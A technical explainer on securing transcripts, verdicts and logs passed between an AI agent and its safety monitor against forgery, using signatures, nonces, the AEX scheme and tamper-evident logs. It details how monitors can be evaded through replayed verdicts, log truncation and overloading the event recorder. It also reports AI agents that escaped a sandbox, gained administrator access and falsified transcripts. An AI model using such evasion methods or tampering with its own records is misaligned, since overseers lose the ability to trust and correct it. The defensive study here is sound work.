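# Securing the channel between an AI system and its safety monitor against forgery

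## What a safety monitor receives and what it means for a message to be genuine

A safety monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that inspects the behaviour of an AI system, called the monitored model, and can flag it or stop it. Companies that let AI models write and run software use monitors to catch actions nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files or copying private data to an outside site.

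A safety monitor usually receives messages about the model's work rather than observing the work directly. The main one is the transcript, a record of the model's inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as run a command). Some monitors also receive activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. After judging what it received, the monitor sends its own message, a verdict such as "allow" or "hold".

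Anyone who can falsify these messages can get past a monitor without causing it to misjudge what it receives. A monitor given a false transcript may assess that transcript correctly but never examine the real behaviour. A correct "hold" also won't stop an action if an "allow" arrives in its place.

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, is the most useful part of a transcript and also among the easiest to falsify without leaving a trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But while someone can check the disk to see whether a file was deleted, the only record of the model's reasoning is the one its own server made.

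### One request, followed from start to finish

Suppose a software company has a coding agent, a language model equipped with tools, tidy up a code repository. Partway through, the agent asks to delete a folder named "archive". Earlier in the session it read an engineer's note warning that this folder holds the only copy of last year's customer records. A monitor with the full transcript should answer "hold". The request travels like this:

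1. The model server, the machine that runs the monitored model, computes the model's reasoning and its request, and writes both into the transcript. It also copies out activations from a few layers of the network.
2. The network carries the transcript and the activations to the monitor, which runs on a different machine.
3. The monitor reads them and produces a verdict.
4. The network carries the verdict to the command runner, the program that can actually delete the folder. On "allow" it runs the command. On "hold" it waits for a person.
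5. The command runner sends any output back to the model server, which adds it to the transcript.
6. A log store keeps the transcript and the verdict for later review.

An attacker can falsify the data at any step, including storage at the end. The model's words in the transcript come from the model server and the results of commands come from the command runner, so a monitor that relies on the transcript relies on both machines. Falsified activations are harder for a reviewer to spot than a falsified transcript, because a person might notice something wrong when reading text, but no one can when reading long columns of numbers.

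In this example the verdict comes before the command runs. As of March 2026, OpenAI's own monitor instead reviewed coding agents' sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). With review after the fact, there is no live verdict to forge, and the review depends entirely on the stored record.

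Tampering with an AI system can start much earlier. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by Bursell, the director of an industry group for hardware-based data protection, lists the places where someone could interfere: the training data, the model (during training, deployment or use), the user's question, and the answer. Poisoned training data changes how a model behaves, but a faithful transcript would still record that behaviour. Changing a question or an answer in transit can instead leave a monitor judging an exchange that never took place.

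### Five properties of a genuine message

The first requirement is *origin*, meaning that the message came from the party named as its sender. Without it, any program that can reach the monitor can submit a transcript in the model server's name, and the monitor would inspect that forgery instead of the coding agent's transcript. Likewise, the command runner would accept an "allow" verdict from any sender.

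*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the content since the sender produced it. If someone replaces "archive" with "temp" in transit, the monitor receives what looks like a request to clear out temporary files and allows it. The command runner, which has the original request, then deletes the customer records.

A message can pass both of these tests and still be a week old. Suppose that last Tuesday the same agent asked to delete a folder that really was disposable, and the monitor rightly allowed it. Someone who kept a copy of that transcript could send it today in place of the current one. Every character would be authentic, but the transcript would lack *freshness*, the property that a message was made for the present exchange, and the monitor would take last Tuesday's request for today's. An attacker could also skip the monitor and replay its old "allow" directly to the command runner.

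*Completeness* means that nothing has been left out. If the engineer's note is missing from the transcript, every remaining line is still true, but it appears to the monitor that the agent had no reason to think the folder mattered. If the whole session is missing, the agent appears to have been idle. Completeness is arguably the hardest of the five to check, because a missing message has no defect to find.

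Finally, a genuine message needs *binding*, which means it must belong to the request it is used for. For example, one agent may ask to list a folder's contents while another asks to delete the folder "archive". The monitor allows the listing and holds the deletion. If the verdicts do not identify their requests, someone can swap them, and the command runner will delete the folder because it received a real and recent verdict that was meant for the listing. Activations need binding too. If activations from the harmless listing arrive attached to the deletion transcript, a monitor that relies on them will find nothing wrong with the deletion, even though it never checked the activations from that request.

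An attacker can also block a message. The effect depends on what the command runner does when no verdict arrives. If it proceeds without one, blocking the "hold" is enough to get the folder deleted. If it waits, blocking stops the agent's work but loses no records.

Secrecy is not on this list. A company will usually want to encrypt its transcripts so that people without the key can't read them, but some forms of encryption let an attacker alter a message without being able to read it.

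### Hashes, keys, certificates and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a transcript of any length into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the transcript produces a very different result. A hash alone does not show where a transcript came from, because anyone can compute one, and a forger who replaces the transcript can also replace the hash beside it. A hash helps the monitor detect forgery when it arrives by a route the forger cannot reach or is protected by a secret key.

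A message authentication code, or MAC, relies on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. A forger without the key cannot produce the right tag. However, because both ends hold the key, either one can produce a valid tag for any message. If the monitor and the command runner share a key, an insider (a person with legitimate access to these systems) who controls the command runner can forge an "allow" message, and an auditor cannot tell afterwards which machine produced it.

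Public-key signatures remove that ambiguity by using two keys. The private key makes signatures, and the matching public key, which can go to anyone, only checks them. The monitor can then sign a verdict that the command runner and any number of auditors can verify but could not have produced themselves. A valid signature shows only that someone or something with use of the private key signed exactly these bytes, not that the message is true.

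The command runner still has to know that a given public key belongs to the monitor and not to an impostor. It can check this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular party. The certificate's issuer may in turn hold a certificate from someone else, and the chain ends at a root key that the command runner already has and trusts. Bursell describes a hardware version, in which a processor uses keys that trace back to its maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, to sign a hash of the software it is running. The command runner has to trust every issuer in the chain, since any one of them could vouch for a false key.

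Signing messages doesn't stop replays, because an old signed message still carries a valid signature. The usual remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the monitor sends to the model server. The server must include the nonce in the transcript it signs. A replayed transcript contains an old nonce, so the monitor rejects it.

The same signature can bind a verdict to a request if it covers the right data. A signature on the word "allow" alone would be valid for any request. If the monitor instead signs the triple (*v*, *H*(*r*), *n*), where *v* is the verdict, *H*(*r*) is the hash of the request and *n* is the command runner's nonce, the verdict applies only to that request in that exchange.

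Completeness is harder to verify. Numbering the messages reveals a gap if someone removes one in transit. For stored records, an append-only log allows new entries but makes any alteration or removal of existing ones detectable. Neither method helps if the model server left something out before numbering or logging.

Signatures also depend on nobody being able to compute one without the private key. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a December 2026 joint statement by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the agencies did not specify which systems were affected, so it is unclear from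 the warning whether any signature method is among them. A day later NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them.

Breaking the signature scheme some years from now would hardly affect a verdict that the command runner uses within seconds. A transcript that an auditor may open in ten years is more exposed, because anyone who can forge the signature by then can fabricate a transcript of events that never happened.

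### Who could forge a message

How much protection these tools give depends on what the forger can reach.

An attacker with access only to the network between the machines can read, copy, delay, drop or alter messages. Signatures and nonces work best against this kind of attacker. If the keys are safe, the attacker can block the transcript of the "archive" request but cannot change or replace it without detection.

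An administrator of the model server is much harder to defend against. She can change the software that writes the transcript, or have the server sign a transcript she has edited, and the signature will verify because the right key made it. An administrator of the monitor's machine can issue verdicts at will. Whoever controls the command runner doesn't need to forge anything, since they can tell it to ignore verdicts. Many insiders hold such rights for ordinary reasons. Asking the operator for assurances doesn't help either. Bursell gives the example of a colleague who promises to run a program in protected hardware; if his promise were enough, the hardware would be unnecessary. A trusted execution environment is meant to solve this problem. It is an isolated part of a computer that, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it, protects data and code even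 when the operating system is compromised.

A technician with physical access to the machine can go further and reach the memory and wiring, which lie beneath anything the software controls. Bursell considers hardware much harder to tamper with than software, but not immune.

By itself, the monitored model can only produce text and request tool calls. It has no direct access to the server's memory or signing key, so its access depends on what its tools can reach. If the coding agent's commands can write to the folder where the log store keeps its files, the model can edit its own record. If they can read an administrator's password, the model gains that administrator's powers.

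This has already happened, at least in part. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all of them small in scale. OpenAI's technical report also describes attempts at tampering, but states that none of those it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That claim rests on OpenAI's word, because Wijk and colleagues had not seen the technical report when they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Separately, OpenAI reports that on July 19 agents obtained administrator access to some of its internal systems. This second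 incident is more troubling for anyone designing a monitor, because the agents began inside a sandbox and ended up with administrator access.

### Forged records and true records of dishonest behaviour

Suppose now that nobody tampers with any message. The coding agent reads the engineer's note, writes in its reasoning that "archive" contains nothing of value, and asks to delete it. The transcript that reaches the monitor is genuine in all five respects, even though the agent's claim about "archive" is false.

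A record is genuine if it matches what the machines actually computed and exchanged, even if the agent's statements in it are false. A model may misstate its reasons, write a program that prints "all tests passed" without running a test, or flatter whatever monitor it supposes is reading. An accurate record would include all of these, so signatures can't detect them and the monitor must use its own judgement to catch them. A record is forged if someone changes it so that it no longer matches the computation, for example if an insider deletes the agent's false sentence or adds an incriminating one the agent never wrote. Forgery can hide the agent's misconduct or blame the agent for someone else's. An insider who deleted the folder himself might alter the transcript to show that the agent did it.

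Protecting the record still helps indirectly against a dishonest model. If the engineer's note and the agent's claim are both intact in the transcript, a monitor can compare them and detect the conflict.

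## Signing the messages that pass between model, monitor and user

### Building a signed record of one call

The coding agent's request to delete "archive" is the output of one call to the model. The model server supplied the full input to that call, which was the company's instructions, the list of tools, and the conversation so far, including the engineer's note about the customer records. A signed record ties this input to this output, so nobody can swap either one without detection.

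Hashing both and signing the hashes sounds sufficient, but a practical problem gets in the way. Programs usually exchange these messages as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content. These two lines mean the same thing:

```
{"tool": "delete_folder", "path": "archive"}
{"path":"archive","tool":"delete_folder"}
```

Their hashes are completely different. A program between the model server and the monitor may reorder a message's fields when passing it on, and the monitor would then reject a genuine message. Both ends therefore convert the message to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before hashing it. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification, sorts the fields, drops optional spaces and writes each number in one way, so that 1 and 1.0 become the same. It turns both lines above into the second one.

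The model server hashes the canonical input and the canonical output. It puts both hashes in a short record with an identifier for the call, the time, the monitor's nonce and the name of the signing key, and signs the record. The monitor converts the messages it received to canonical form, hashes them and compares the results with the hashes in the record. It also checks the signature against the model server's public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. The input hash won't match if someone on the network cut the engineer's note out of the conversation, and the output hash won't match if they changed "archive" to "temp".

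The verdict that travels back needs the same care. Suppose an attacker has copied a signed "allow". What they can do with it depends on what else the monitor signed:

| What the monitor signs | What an attacker with a copy can do |
| --- | --- |
| "allow" | Approve any request, for as long as the command runner accepts the key |
| "allow" and the time | Approve any other request until the command runner considers the verdict too old |
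| "allow" and the hash of the request | Approve an identical request later, when the folder may hold something else |
| "allow", the hash of the request and the command runner's nonce | Delay or block the verdict, but not reuse it |

Even with the last version, an auditor cannot tell from the command to delete "archive" whether the monitor saw the engineer's note. If the signed verdict also includes a hash of the transcript that the monitor read, the auditor can check it against the stored transcript to see whether the monitor judged the full session or a trimmed one.

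### AEX, a proposed scheme for signing model calls

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026) proposes a way to add such records to the programming interfaces (APIs) through which customers use language models. The paper is mainly about dishonest resellers. It cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues, who found 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official model APIs, and 187 research papers that had used them. Tests to identify the model behind the service failed on 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated. Like a monitor, a customer of such a service sees only messages that have passed through other people's machines.

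AEX adds one field to a model's response and changes nothing else. The field contains a hash of the request, a hash of the response and a signature over both. Guan calls this an attestation, but it does not require special hardware. The signer can be any party whose key the recipient trusts. The cryptography is standard (the canonical form described above, SHA-256 and Ed25519, a common signature method). A fixed label at the start of each hashed item prevents a hash of one kind from passing as another.

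The customer chooses how much of the request the signature covers. In the strictest mode it covers every field, which causes problems if the company's own gateway adds, say, a tracking number to each request. The customer can instead exclude certain top-level fields or list the only ones to include. Listing fields also records which of them were absent, so if the customer lists "tools" but sends none, nobody along the way can give the model a tool for deleting folders undetected. Fields outside the signature can still be changed freely, so a monitor that relies on AEX would have to check which mode the customer chose.

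Nonces are optional in AEX. Without one, an old signed exchange is easier to replay. Identical requests also produce the same hash, so an observer can guess a short request by hashing likely candidates. A customer can mark the signature as required, in which case a service that cannot provide one should return an error. If the customer accepted unsigned answers, an attacker could get around the scheme by removing the signature.

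#### Streamed answers

Long answers usually arrive in pieces as the model writes them. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent how to free up disk space, and the reply comes as "Delete archive", "only after copying it" and "to the backup server". Anyone who cuts the connection after the first piece leaves the engineer with dangerous advice without altering a word.

AEX handles this with a running hash. Leaving out the fixed labels, it works like this:

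*c*₀ = *H*(*r*, *e*)

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*i*, *C*ᵢ))

Here *r* is the hash of the request, *e* is the hash of the request as the server actually ran it (the same as *r* if nobody rewrote it), and *C*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of the answer. Each new value depends on the one before. After three pieces the server signs *c*₃ and attaches the signature to the last piece. As the pieces arrive, the recipient computes the same chain. If any piece is missing, added, changed or out of order, the result differs from the signed value. If the final signature never comes, the recipient knows the answer is incomplete. Because the chain starts from *r*, nobody can attach the answer to a different request.

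The server can also sign checkpoints as it sends an answer. If the connection drops, the recipient can then distinguish an answer that was genuine up to the break from one it cannot verify at all.

This provides completeness only within a single answer. AEX signs each call separately, so an auditor who receives nine of ten signed calls will find nine valid signatures and cannot tell from them that a call is missing.

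#### Software that legitimately rewrites messages

Many companies run software that changes messages between the customer and the model for good reasons. It may fill in default settings, add policy text, remove personal data or join the pieces of a stream into one reply. A simple signature check would fail after any of these changes, just as it would after tampering.

Under AEX, each trusted program that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing the request's hashes before and after the change. The recipient checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain from the request the customer sent to the one the server ran. For answers, the model's server signs the original, each program signs its own change, and the last hash must match the answer that arrived. AEX does not allow checkpoints on rewritten answers, because a signature on the first half of the original doesn't cover the first half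 of the new version.

The recipient can verify the chain without seeing the earlier versions, which is awkward for a monitor. Suppose a privacy filter deletes a sentence in which the agent admits that "archive" holds the only copy of the records. The monitor would learn that a named program changed the answer, but not what the program removed. Guan says explicitly that AEX does not prove that a rewrite was correct, reasonable or minimal.

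#### What AEX leaves unproven, and what it costs

Guan also cautions that a valid AEX signature does not prove that the answer is true, that the model saw no hidden instructions, or that the provider ran a particular model on particular hardware. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer vouched for the exchange. Even then, a company that has signed one record of a call can't later produce a different one without contradicting its own signature.

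The computing overhead appears to be small. In Guan's prototype, the median time to verify a simple response was 0.495 milliseconds, rising to 1.491 milliseconds for a streamed answer that another program had rewritten. Language models often take seconds to answer, so an extra millisecond or two would hardly matter. However, all 100 test runs used one computer, with a simulator in place of a real model, so they are weak evidence of performance over long distances or under heavy load. The harder part is probably getting every provider and gateway to adopt the same format. Guan's paper came with no independent implementations.

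### The reasoning blocks that model companies return

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already return a protected version of their models' reasoning, but for a different purpose, which is to let the model continue from where it left off. Their servers often keep nothing between calls, so the customer's software stores the conversation, including an encrypted block of reasoning, and sends it back each time.

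Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes a "signature" field that contains the full reasoning of its model, Claude, in encrypted form. When a customer sends back the block containing this field, the API uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, which act as a "save state" while the model waits for a tool. Gemini 3 models return an error if a required signature is missing. However, developers can skip this validation for tool calls from other sources, such as another company's model, so a history that Google's server accepts is not proof that Gemini made every tool call in it.

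OpenAI describes its version as encrypted reasoning that lets a conversation continue when OpenAI's servers do not store it, as under zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

A customer's own monitor gains little from any of these blocks, because it can't read them and probably can't check them either. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the OpenAI and Anthropic versions in May 2026. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) reported that Anthropic's "signature" field did not seem to contain a public-key signature. Both companies' blocks looked like authenticated encryption, in which the same secret key creates a block and checks it. If so, only someone with the provider's key can confirm that a block is genuine.

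The monitor can read a summary of Claude's reasoning, but a different model writes that summary, and it can mislead. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning behind some summaries and found that a considerable number were unfaithful. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a mathematics contest problem and stated the answer before trying to solve it, while the summary described a patient derivation. Even a perfect signature on that summary would not have revealed the discrepancy.

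#### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

Green's main finding was that the blocks were not bound to a single session or account. Every attempt to alter them failed, but both companies' servers accepted unaltered blocks in other sessions, and even in other customers' accounts. When he reported this, OpenAI said it could not reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

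In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks from all three companies were largely reusable across sessions, users and models. An attacker could use this to expose reasoning the companies meant to hide, or to plant reasoning that influenced a model without appearing in the visible conversation. The attacks required ordinary customer access, and the whole study used about $30,000 in API credits. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the same attacks then stopped working. They recommended tying each block to its user and conversation, but warned that this could break software that shortens a conversation or switches models partway through.

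Anthropic now does much of this on its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block is tied to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If any of these change, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the block. Only certain other models can read it, and blocks from four models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. Anthropic says in a support article of the same name that it does this to make distillation harder, meaning the use of Claude's reasoning to train a rival model without permission. The check on earlier messages applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

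Google Cloud also tells developers to return its signatures only within the same conversation, model and project. If the earlier messages have changed, Google's service drops the mismatched reasoning from the model's input without returning an error. Anthropic's API does the same when a customer switches to a model that can't read a block. A stored conversation may therefore include reasoning blocks that the model didn't use in its next answer. Anthropic's responses list the dropped blocks, and an auditor would need that list to know what the model saw.

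### Who can use the key

How much a signature tells the monitor depends on who could have used the key.

If the model server keeps its private key in an ordinary file, an administrator who can read the file can copy the key and use it to sign false transcripts on her own laptop, even months later. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device designed to prevent this copying. It creates the key, keeps it inside and makes signatures on request. But it cannot distinguish a real transcript from an edited one, and it will sign either for any program with permission to use it. An administrator who controls the model server can therefore still get a forgery signed, but only while she has that access. The company can restrict which programs may use the device and keep a separate record of each request to it. It can also create the key inside a secure enclave, so that only particular software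 can use the key.

A stolen key does more damage when more machines share it. Green inferred from his tests that each provider was probably using a single key for all customers' reasoning. If so, one theft would expose all of that provider's customers. In the running example, the model server and the monitor also need separate keys, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot sign for the other.

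Under AEX, signers publish their public keys at a standard web address. As Guan points out, finding a key there is no reason to trust it, so the monitor needs its own list of approved signers.

Companies periodically replace, or rotate, their keys so that a stolen one is useful for less time. But Guan advises keeping the old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to verify the records they cover, which means ten years for a transcript that an auditor may open ten years from now.

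Rotating keys doesn't stop a thief from backdating. The signer writes the time in the record, so anyone with a stolen key from last year can sign a new transcript and date it last year. The signature will be valid, so the auditor can expose the forgery only with outside evidence, such as a list of that year's transcripts that the thief could not change.

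## Keeping a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

An auditor who suspects that a transcript was backdated needs a list of past transcripts that nobody could have changed without being noticed. An ordinary log file isn't enough, because an administrator can edit it in a text editor. She can also edit the file of an append-only log, but anyone who holds a small piece of evidence she can't reach can detect the change.

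### Hash chains

A hash chain does for a whole log what AEX's running hash does for a streamed answer. The log store starts from a fixed value *h*₀ and, for each new entry *e*ᵢ, computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *H* again stands for hashing and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the log of the coding agent's session has four entries:

1. The agent opens the engineer's note.
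2. The agent asks to delete "archive".
3. The monitor answers "hold".
4. An engineer refuses the deletion.

An insider who wants to hide the note edits entry 1, which changes *h*₁. Since *h*₁ is an input to *h*₂, *h*₂ changes too, and so on up to *h*₄. An auditor who copied *h*₄ yesterday and recomputes the chain today will get a different result. The latest value, called the head, is only 32 bytes long but depends on every entry so far.

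But computing a hash takes no key, so the insider can recompute all four values after her edit. The new file is consistent, and only an older copy of the head reveals the edit. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for deciding which tool calls an AI agent may make, acknowledges this limitation in its own hash chain. The system therefore gives operators the current head on request, so they can store it somewhere that doesn't allow changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that an append-only log the operator runs within its own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

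### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a log of a million entries, an auditor must rehash every entry after it. If each entry is a kilobyte, the auditor must fetch about a gigabyte to verify one entry.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root. With four entries it looks like this:

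```
            root
          /      \
       p12        p34
      /   \      /   \
    a1     a2  a3     a4
```

Here *a*₁ is the hash of entry 1, *p*₁₂ is the hash of *a*₁ and *a*₂ joined, and the root is the hash of *p*₁₂ and *p*₃₄, so changing any entry changes the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor already has the root and wants to confirm entry 3, the monitor's "hold". The log store sends her the entry and two hashes, *a*₄ and *p*₁₂. She hashes the entry to get *a*₃, combines it with *a*₄ to get *p*₃₄, combines *p*₁₂ with *p*₃₄, and compares the result with her root. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which helps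 if they concern other customers.

A *consistency proof* shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The new root is the hash of the old root and *p*₅₆, the combined hash of the two new entries. An auditor who kept the old root needs only *p*₅₆ to compute and check the new one. Someone who had changed any of the first four entries could not find a value of *p*₅₆ that, hashed with the old root, gave the new root. Other sizes can need more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of 2²⁰ entries.

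These two proofs are central to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). Crosby and Wallach assumed that the machine keeping the log might be dishonest, that powerful insiders might control it, and that nobody would know when it had stopped behaving correctly. They proposed that auditors regularly challenge the machine for proofs, which offer no protection if no auditor requests them. In benchmarks, they reported more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second, and *Right to History* (2026) notes that their method needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

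The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, whose current specification is RFC 9162. Any issuer in a certificate chain can vouch for a false key, so Certificate Transparency records websites' certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. According to *Right to History*, it now protects billions of certificates.

### Destroying old keys

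Suppose an attacker breaks into the log store on Wednesday and finds the key that protects its entries. With an ordinary key, the attacker could rewrite Monday's entries and compute valid tags for the new versions. *Forward security* prevents this by replacing the key after each entry and destroying the old one. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates from 1998, applied it to message authentication codes (MACs) for access logs. In simplified form, it works like this:

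*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*k*ᵢ)

The machine computes the tag *t*ᵢ for the current entry, derives the next key with the function *F*, and erases *k*ᵢ. *F* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so an attacker who breaks in at entry 500 finds *k*₅₀₀ and can compute every later key but no earlier one. The auditor keeps the first key on a separate machine and can recompute all the tags from it.

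*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method with the same aim that needs little computation and also stops the attacker from reading the earlier entries.

An attacker who breaks in on Wednesday can record whatever they like from then on. Forward security also does little against an administrator who controlled the machine from the first entry, because she could have copied the first key before the machine erased it. It protects much better against a break-in, including one by an AI agent. The OpenAI agents that obtained administrator access on July 19 started in a sandbox, so a forward-secure log kept outside the sandbox could have protected the entries showing how they got out.

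### Removing the newest entries

If an insider deletes entries 3 and 4 from the end of the session log, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid hash chain. This is a *truncation* attack, and it is useful to an attacker because the newest entries are often the ones that show the break-in.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that forward security alone doesn't stop an attacker from deleting recent log entries unnoticed. An earlier research system, KennyLoggings, stored its integrity tags in plain text beside the log. An attacker with full administrator access could delete the recent entries and restore an older tag that matched the remaining ones. In the researchers' formal model, this attack succeeded every time.

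Their own system, Nitro, records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening or deleting a file. It combines all the entries into one running tag *T*:

*T* ← *T* ⊕ MAC(*k*, *e*)

The symbol ⊕ means combining two values bit by bit. Nitro replaces the key *k* after every entry, so to take the last entry back out of *T*, an attacker would need a key that no longer exists. Nitro also periodically saves a copy of *T* to disk so that an auditor can tell roughly where tampering began. It encrypts these copies with values derived from secrets it then overwrites, so the attacker can't reuse the copies.

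Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro with two attack scenarios from earlier research, repeating the experiments 20 times. Nitro detected the alteration every time and correctly identified the entries that remained unmodified. It can't stop an attacker from wiping the disk, in which case the auditor learns that the log is gone but not what was in it.

### Changing an entry before it is sealed

Many logging systems place events in a queue and process them a moment later. An attacker who gains administrator access quickly enough can edit the queue before the system computes the tags. The system then tags the altered entries, so they pass every later check.

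Nitro closes this gap by computing the tag as part of handling each event, inside the kernel (the core of the operating system). Other systems use special hardware. Some prevent later tampering altogether by immediately sending each event to a separate device that doesn't allow rewriting. However, these designs tend to be slow and to need equipment that many data centres don't have. In a direct comparison, Nitro's overhead averaged less than a tenth of that of NoDrop, which relies on a feature of Intel processors to isolate the log.

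Zhao and colleagues measured overhead as extra processor time on virtual machines with 36 logical cores. QuickLog2, the best earlier system of the same kind, added between 15.9% and 895.1%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in everyday workloads such as web browsing. With the settings they chose, Nitro's average overhead stayed below 32% across the seven stress tests, which generate far more events than normal use. Nitro also used about 345 megabytes of ordinary memory and up to 65 megabytes in the kernel.

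The differences in lost data were even more striking. The table gives the range across the seven stress tests:

| System | Designed to detect tampering? | Share of log data lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% to 98.0% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.8% to 52.1% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 lost almost a third of the log even in its best result, which came from compiling the Linux kernel, the kind of job a coding agent might routinely do. Nitro lost nothing in that test. The results for eAudit suggest that adding tags to an existing logger can make its records easier to verify but much less complete.

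### Events that never reach the log

An attacker can also overload the recorder deliberately. *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025) describes an attack in which a program generates so many events that the recorder drops some of them, including the ones the attacker wants to hide. In a demonstration against Sysdig, a widely used open-source recorder, nearly all events were missing while the malicious commands ran. The attack needed no special privileges and only five concurrent threads, so an agent that is allowed to run commands might be able to do this without touching the log.

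Mao and colleagues' remedy is Venus, a replacement for the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which program runs next. Venus is designed to give the recorder enough time to process events, and it can hold back programs that produce them too quickly. In settings where other schedulers lost 39% to 98% of events, they observed no losses with Venus. Average running times were also 0.25% to 3.42% shorter than with the three schedulers they compared it with. However, Venus makes its decisions with a learned model, so the experiments don't guarantee that it will never lose events.

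Better scheduling doesn't help if the logger never runs for an event. The agent's software may not call the logger for some actions, or an insider may have turned it off, and hash chains and Merkle trees can't reveal either problem.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the software company shows its own safety team the full log but shows a customer's auditor a version that omits the "archive" session. Each log has a valid root and inclusion proofs and is consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither the team nor the auditor can detect this *split view* alone.

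If the two readers compare roots for the same number of entries, they will see that the roots differ, and the operator will have contradicted itself if it signed both. But the readers may not know about each other, or may have no reason to compare.

Readers can leave the comparison to a *witness*, a party outside the operator's control that keeps a copy of each new head or root. A careful witness also asks for a consistency proof before signing a new root, and readers then accept only roots with the witness's signature. The operator would have to corrupt the witness to maintain two versions of the log, and can make that harder by using several independent witnesses.

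A counter also helps. If the witness knows the log had 9,412 entries at noon, the operator can't later present 9,400 entries as the full log for that morning. Trusted hardware can serve a similar purpose. *Right to History* describes an earlier design called attested append-only memory, which puts a small append-only log inside a trusted part of the machine. This design reduced performance by only about 4% in a system that kept several machines in agreement.

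Log entries added since the witness's last check have no outside protection. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* quotes developer Brian Kuan as saying that the July intrusion at Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. That averages about 150 an hour, so a witness that checks the log hourly could leave the records of that many actions open to removal.

A *heartbeat* is a message that the log store sends at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. If it sends the current head and count to the witness every minute, an attacker can remove at most about a minute's entries unnoticed, and cutting the connection sets off an alarm. But a network failure sets off the same alarm. Someone has to investigate every alarm, or attackers will learn that they can safely cut the connection.

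### Log formats for AI agents in 2026

Several proposals now apply these methods to AI agents. Two are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and neither of these is an adopted standard.

#### Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the more detailed of the two. The IETF lists the first version, from March, as an individual submission, and a second version followed in August. Each record is a JSON object that contains the hash of the previous record in canonical form, and signatures are optional. Sharif estimates that each signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 10 to 20 megabytes of storage for them.

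People who had tried to build the first version pointed out that a log written after an action can't prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. So the August version requires a refusal to be on record before the action would have run. In high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent must also be on record before it runs. For the "archive" request, the log would need one record of the decision and, if the deletion went ahead, another of the result.

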